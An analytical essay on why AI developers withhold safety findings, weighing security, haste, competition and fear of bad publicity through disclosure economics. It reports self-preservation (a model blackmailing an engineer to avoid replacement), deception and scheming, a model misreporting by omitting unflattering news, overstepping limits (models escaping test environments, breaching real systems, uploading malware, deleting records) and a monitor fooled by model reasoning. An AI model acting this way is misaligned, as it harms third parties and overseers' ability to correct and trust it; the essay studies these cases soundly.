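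Security explains the withholding of the late 2026 cryptography findings much better than competitive secrecy does. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, said that the companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They had already told the government about the weaknesses. Embarrassment and rivalry are unlikely motives, since the discoveries were impressive and two direct competitors issued the statement together. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure in such cases, but warns in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026) that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside a few laboratories.

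### Haste

A company rushing to release a model may do so before finishing the documentation. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, made this criticism of Google in April 2025, when the company published a six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after releasing the model. Fortune quoted him as describing "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency" as companies rushed their models to market. Google denied breaking its commitments.

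Haste could reasonably explain a late model card, and also one with little detail if the company had cut its testing short. But a company that was short of time would fill in the gaps later. Google later published the detailed report it had promised on Gemini 2.5, but still left out the number of parameters and the total computing power used to train it. Its engineers must have known both figures before the training run ended, and including them would have taken little time.

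## Testing whether fear of bad publicity explains the withholding

Fear of bad publicity probably explains some of what developers withhold, especially research that makes their products or their industry look bad. But there is less evidence for this than for competitive secrecy, and the most direct evidence comes from anonymous employees. Anthropic, the best-documented case, kept publishing embarrassing findings after two rounds of bad press. Companies that publish nothing also get criticised, so concern for reputation can lead a company to disclose more as well as less.

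### Why silence should look bad, and when it works

A reputational penalty is the loss of public, political or commercial standing that follows an unflattering disclosure. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that a company can't escape this penalty by keeping quiet. Verrecchia later modified their argument by adding a cost of disclosure.

Suppose three companies run the same test for deception. Company A's model fails 10 times in 1,000, B's fails 50 times and C's fails 90 times. Each company can publish its result or stay silent, but it can't lie. Customers know that all three ran the test, and they know the three scores, but not which company got which score.

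If nobody publishes, customers expect 50 failures from each model, so A publishes. That raises the expected figure for the other two to 70, so B publishes as well, which exposes C. Economists call this unravelling.

It depends on customers knowing that C has a result. Ronald Dye dropped that assumption in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). If some companies have nothing to report, a company with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one of them.

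Suppose each company has an even chance of having run the test, and customers expect 50 failures from an untested model. A company that ran the test is equally likely to have found 10, 50 or 90 failures. Companies with the two better results still publish. A silent company is now three times as likely to be untested as to be hiding a result of 90, so customers expect 0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 90, or 60 failures. If C stays silent, customers therefore expect 30 fewer failures than it actually found.

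| Chance that a company ran the test | Failures customers expect from a silent company | Failures C hides by staying silent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51 | 39 |
| 50% | 60 | 30 |
| 90% | 80 | 10 |
| 100% | 90 | 0 |

Frontier AI is often near the top of this table. DeepSeek's report on R1 includes no safety evaluations, and readers can't tell from it whether the company ran any. A company can also avoid bad results by never running the test. But if it publishes a result for one model, readers are more likely to notice when it doesn't publish one for the next.

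Customers may also be too trusting. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, reports laboratory experiments in which one player decided whether to show another a number. Players showed high numbers and hid low ones, and those guessing the hidden numbers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. People who choose an AI model rarely get such feedback about results the developer withheld.

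### The blackmail headlines of May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with a system card that described a test in which the model played an assistant at a fictional company. The model was given emails implying that an engineer was about to replace it with another AI system and that he was having an affair. Anthropic also instructed it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Anthropic reported that the model often threatened to reveal the affair, and that it did so in 84 per cent of runs even when the emails said that the new system shared its values.

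Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. When the model had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge.

Besides the blackmail, Anthropic published other findings that a cautious publicist would have cut. It reported that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had advised against deploying an early version of the model because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic also wrote that early versions would readily plan terrorist attacks when prompted, and that it had accidentally left a relevant dataset out of training. It restored the dataset and judged the problem largely fixed.

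The coverage included Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) and the BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed*. The BBC explained in the article, but not in the headline, that the model had only two options. Fortune (2025) credited Anthropic with releasing its models with a full safety report, while Google and OpenAI had drawn criticism for late or missing ones.

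The next month, Anthropic published a follow-up study that put models from several developers through a similar scenario. Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95 per cent, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent each, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. The study prolonged attention to the blackmail, and Anthropic's model had the highest rate of the five. But it also showed that rivals' models behaved similarly, so a company worried about its image might have wanted to publish it too.

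The next three cards show what happened to the test:

| Card | Where blackmail appears | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Its own section, "Opportunistic blackmail" | 84 per cent of runs in one version |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | A section on blackmail and sabotage for self-preservation | Two deceptive actions in about 52,000 prompts, across a wider set of scenarios |
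| Claude Haiku 4.5, October 2025 | A section on the set of tests that includes it | No full results; an "almost perfect" rate of good behaviour |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | No heading | A score for self-preservation, one of more than 20 in an automated audit |

Within six months the word "blackmail" had disappeared from the headings. Anthropic had retired the test after its models almost stopped failing it. Fear of bad publicity probably wasn't the motive, because a company protecting its image would have had good reason to keep announcing near-zero rates of blackmail.

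The Haiku 4.5 card is the most informative of the four. In it, Anthropic said it chose not to report the full results because the model had often remarked that it might be in a test, so its good behaviour proved little. Fear of bad publicity would not lead a company to withhold flattering results. However, Anthropic did not apply this standard consistently. A month earlier, it had published Sonnet 4.5's results in full, with a warning about the same problem.

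Anthropic also kept reporting some findings that looked bad. The May card said Opus 4 might lock users out of systems or email the press and police about wrongdoing in extreme test scenarios. This behaviour had its own section in the Sonnet 4.5 card. It was also among the key findings for Opus 4.5, where Anthropic reported that it still happened occasionally and advised caution.

Anthropic also reported an embarrassing finding in the Opus 4.5 card. In one simulated exercise, an early version of the model found news reports that Anthropic had closed its interpretability research amid a scandal. It knew the user couldn't see the reports and wrote a false summary that left them out. Anthropic gave this finding its own heading, "Omitting concerning information about Anthropic".

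Readers can no longer track the 84 per cent figure in the November card, because its general self-preservation score measures something broader. The card also has no heading for Apollo, although it has one for the UK AI Security Institute. Outsiders can't attribute these changes to the headlines without knowing why Anthropic made them.

### The security-test incidents of 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic began searching its own records two days later. It published its findings on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

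During hacking exercises built by an outside partner, three Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public library of code, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the intrusion.

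Anthropic published a longer assessment on 9 September. Infosecurity Magazine led its report with a fourth incident that the company's first search had missed. But Anthropic had also withdrawn much of its July interpretation, which was probably more damaging.

| Subject | Anthropic's account in July | Anthropic's account in September |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause | Closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure | Two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning and recklessness |
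| Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation | Taken at face value | Biased, given strong evidence to the contrary |
| The internal model that stopped its attack | A reason for "cautious optimism" | Possibly lucky, since it continued in most reruns |
| Claude Opus 4.7's attack | Took credentials and reached several hundred rows of data | Also deleted records |
| Earliest incident | April 2026 | January 2026 |

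Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's statements, and that its tests before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. One type of monitor would have missed the original Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing was real.

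A company governed by fear of bad publicity could have left the milder July account in place. Anthropic's September account is less flattering, though it still offers some reassurance that the models stuck to their assigned task, never tried to hide what they had done, and would probably not behave this way in ordinary use.

The system cards changed as well. Anthropic identified the three incidents on 24 July, the date on its card for Claude Opus 5. In that card it described the alignment risk from its Fable 5 model as very low. Less than six weeks later, it raised the rating to "low" for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 and attributed the change to the incidents. On 22 September it kept the higher rating for Opus 5.5 and stated in the summary that this model refused malicious requests less often than any other it had tested.

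The November card for Mythos 5.2 is a more mixed case. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic reported that in 43 per cent of its automated audits, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape what it did. A higher figure makes every other alignment result less reliable, so publishing it was candid. But cheema objects that the wording is confusing and that Anthropic barely estimates how far the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Readers therefore cannot tell how much to discount the good results.

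A developer that is candid about one subject is evidently not always candid about others. Mowshowitz was harsher about another part of the same card, which covers one of the risks from models acting autonomously, and headed that part of his review "We Are Being Gaslit Here".

### Why Anthropic's record cannot settle the question

Anthropic had unusually strong reasons to disclose the incidents. After OpenAI's announcement, outsiders were bound to ask whether other developers had similar cases. Anthropic also had to tell the affected organisations, any of which could have gone public. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that on 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident involving Mythos 5. By September the company had agreed to let METR read the transcripts and interview its staff. In Dye's terms, the chance that outsiders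 would know Anthropic had something to report was close to 100 per cent, so it had little to gain from silence.

The company also loses less from candour than its rivals might. It presents itself as safety-minded, so customers who chose it for that reason may see a frank report as proof of quality. In the September assessment, it cited the difficulty of testing alignment as one reason to support slower AI development across the industry. Bad news about its own models therefore supports its policy position, a benefit that a company arguing for faster development would not get.

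If bad headlines deter disclosure, they may mainly deter companies other than the one in the news. A rival that read the blackmail coverage could have decided not to run similar tests, and outsiders would have seen only that it published no such results.

Even at Anthropic, outsiders can see only what the company chose to publish. Suppose it found 20 embarrassing results in the year before a scandal and published 15, then found 30 in the year after and again published 15. The number published would stay the same, but the share would fall from 75 to 50 per cent. Cotra argues that no company's public safety claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI, so a gap between what a company finds and what it publishes could easily exist.

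### Reports of suppressed research

The direct evidence of suppression comes from journalists. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the newspaper cited seven current and former scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* recounts that the company also imposed a six-month embargo on papers it considered strategic. One researcher could not imagine the company publishing the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer today.

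Those rules fit competitive secrecy, but another part of the story supports the reputational explanation. In Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said the company had held back work showing that Google's own models performed worse than others. They also said it had held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which Google had no reason to find embarrassing. Google may have wanted to avoid a public quarrel, which is a broader concern about publicity.

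Google DeepMind told the Financial Times that it had always been committed to advancing AI research and that its updated rules preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the company said it did not block papers on security weaknesses, but gave affected companies time to fix them before publication.

Outsiders can't easily check either account. The scientists were anonymous, and without a list of rejected papers nobody can tell how many the company held back or whether it rejected some because they were weak. The dispute was also about research papers, which go through a different process from system cards.

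In December 2025 Wired reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy. The article's opening, quoted in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, relies on four anonymous people and links the change to at least two departures from the economic research team. One of those who left was the economist Tom Cunningham. In a farewell message, he described a tension between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

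OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope. In an internal message that Wired obtained, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that a leading AI company should build solutions as well as raise problems.

If the four sources are right, this is better evidence of a reputational motive than the DeepMind case, because a forecast of job losses could turn voters and legislators against the industry but would not help Google or Anthropic build a model. Landymore also notes in *Closed Book* that OpenAI had long published research on the economic impact of its technology. *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), which OpenAI employees wrote with a University of Pennsylvania researcher, estimated that language models could affect at least half the tasks of about 19 per cent of American workers. This earlier work allows a comparison over time, but the reports name no finished study that OpenAI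 blocked, and a company can redirect a research team for ordinary reasons.

### Investigations and dismissals

A company might fear regulators as well as bad publicity. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026) reported that the commission had begun its investigation that summer and wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

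The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received such demands, according to Axios (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, October 2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

Anthropic and OpenAI had published accounts of their models breaking into real systems. Other developers could conclude that disclosure attracts investigators, although nobody has shown that these accounts prompted the subpoenas, and the commission would probably have learned of such serious incidents anyway.

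Legal risk could also encourage either silence or disclosure. The commission is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices, so a company that says little about safety gives it fewer statements to challenge, but a company that has already described its failures frankly is harder to accuse of deceiving customers about them. The subpoenas came too late to explain anything published before the summer of 2026, so any effect would appear in later cards and incident reports.

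Employees can also face penalties. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press (October 2026) gives both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

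The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that this was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't decide between these accounts without seeing the messages and the rules. A company may legitimately punish leaks of confidential information, whatever the subject. But even if OpenAI's account is correct, the dismissals could reduce candour, because staff who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator are likely to say less. Clear permission helps. Anthropic's agreement with METR for the September investigation, for example, explicitly allows employees to share confidential information.

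### The penalty for saying nothing

Google and xAI both drew criticism for releasing models without cards. In April 2025 a Google spokesperson told Fortune that documents on Gemini 2.5 Pro were "forthcoming", and a week later the magazine reported that none had appeared. Withholding documents can therefore bring bad publicity too, though nobody has measured whether the criticism harmed Google more than the blackmail story harmed Anthropic.

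A company can mostly end criticism of a missing card by publishing one, whatever it contains, but publishing a bad finding exposes it to new criticism. A company that wanted to avoid both would publish a card on time, include the expected tests and describe poor results mildly. Simula made a similar charge against Anthropic's June 2026 card. Fear of bad publicity may therefore affect how companies present findings more than whether they publish them, and a yes-or-no count of disclosures would not show this.

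### What would show a reputational effect

No published study appears to have measured how bad publicity changes what AI developers disclose. The nearest evidence is about companies in general. *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?* (S. P. Kothari, Susan Shu and Peter Wysocki, 2009) found that when American companies announced dividend changes and forecasts, their share prices reacted more strongly to bad news than to good. The paper's preferred explanation is that managers let good news leak out early and hold back bad news until they have to announce it.

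A researcher could compare AI developers' tests that drew bad press with those that did not. Suppose that after a scandal a company keeps 5 of the 10 tests that journalists wrote about and 8 of 10 others, a gap of 30 percentage points. Some of that gap may have other causes, such as tests going out of date. If a rival that escaped the coverage keeps 7 of the first group and 8 of the second, a gap of 10 points, then the press probably accounts for about 20 of the 30 points. A convincing comparison would need many more tests and companies.

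A simpler check would use Anthropic's cards of June and September 2026. Of the 48 test headings in the June card, 22 are missing from the September card. If the missing tests had worse results in June than the ones Anthropic kept, that would suggest selection for favorable results. Better results would fit the company's habit of retiring tests that its models pass easily. Researchers would first have to trace results that Anthropic moved into its general audit.

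If outside evaluators such as METR, SecureBio and the government institutes published a list of the findings they gave each company before a model's release, readers could see what share appeared in the model card and whether unfavourable findings were more likely to be missing. Confidentiality terms may currently prevent this.

Internal records would be the best evidence, because they could show an executive cutting a result and saying why. The Federal Trade Commission can demand such records, and a court case over the OpenAI dismissals might also make some public.
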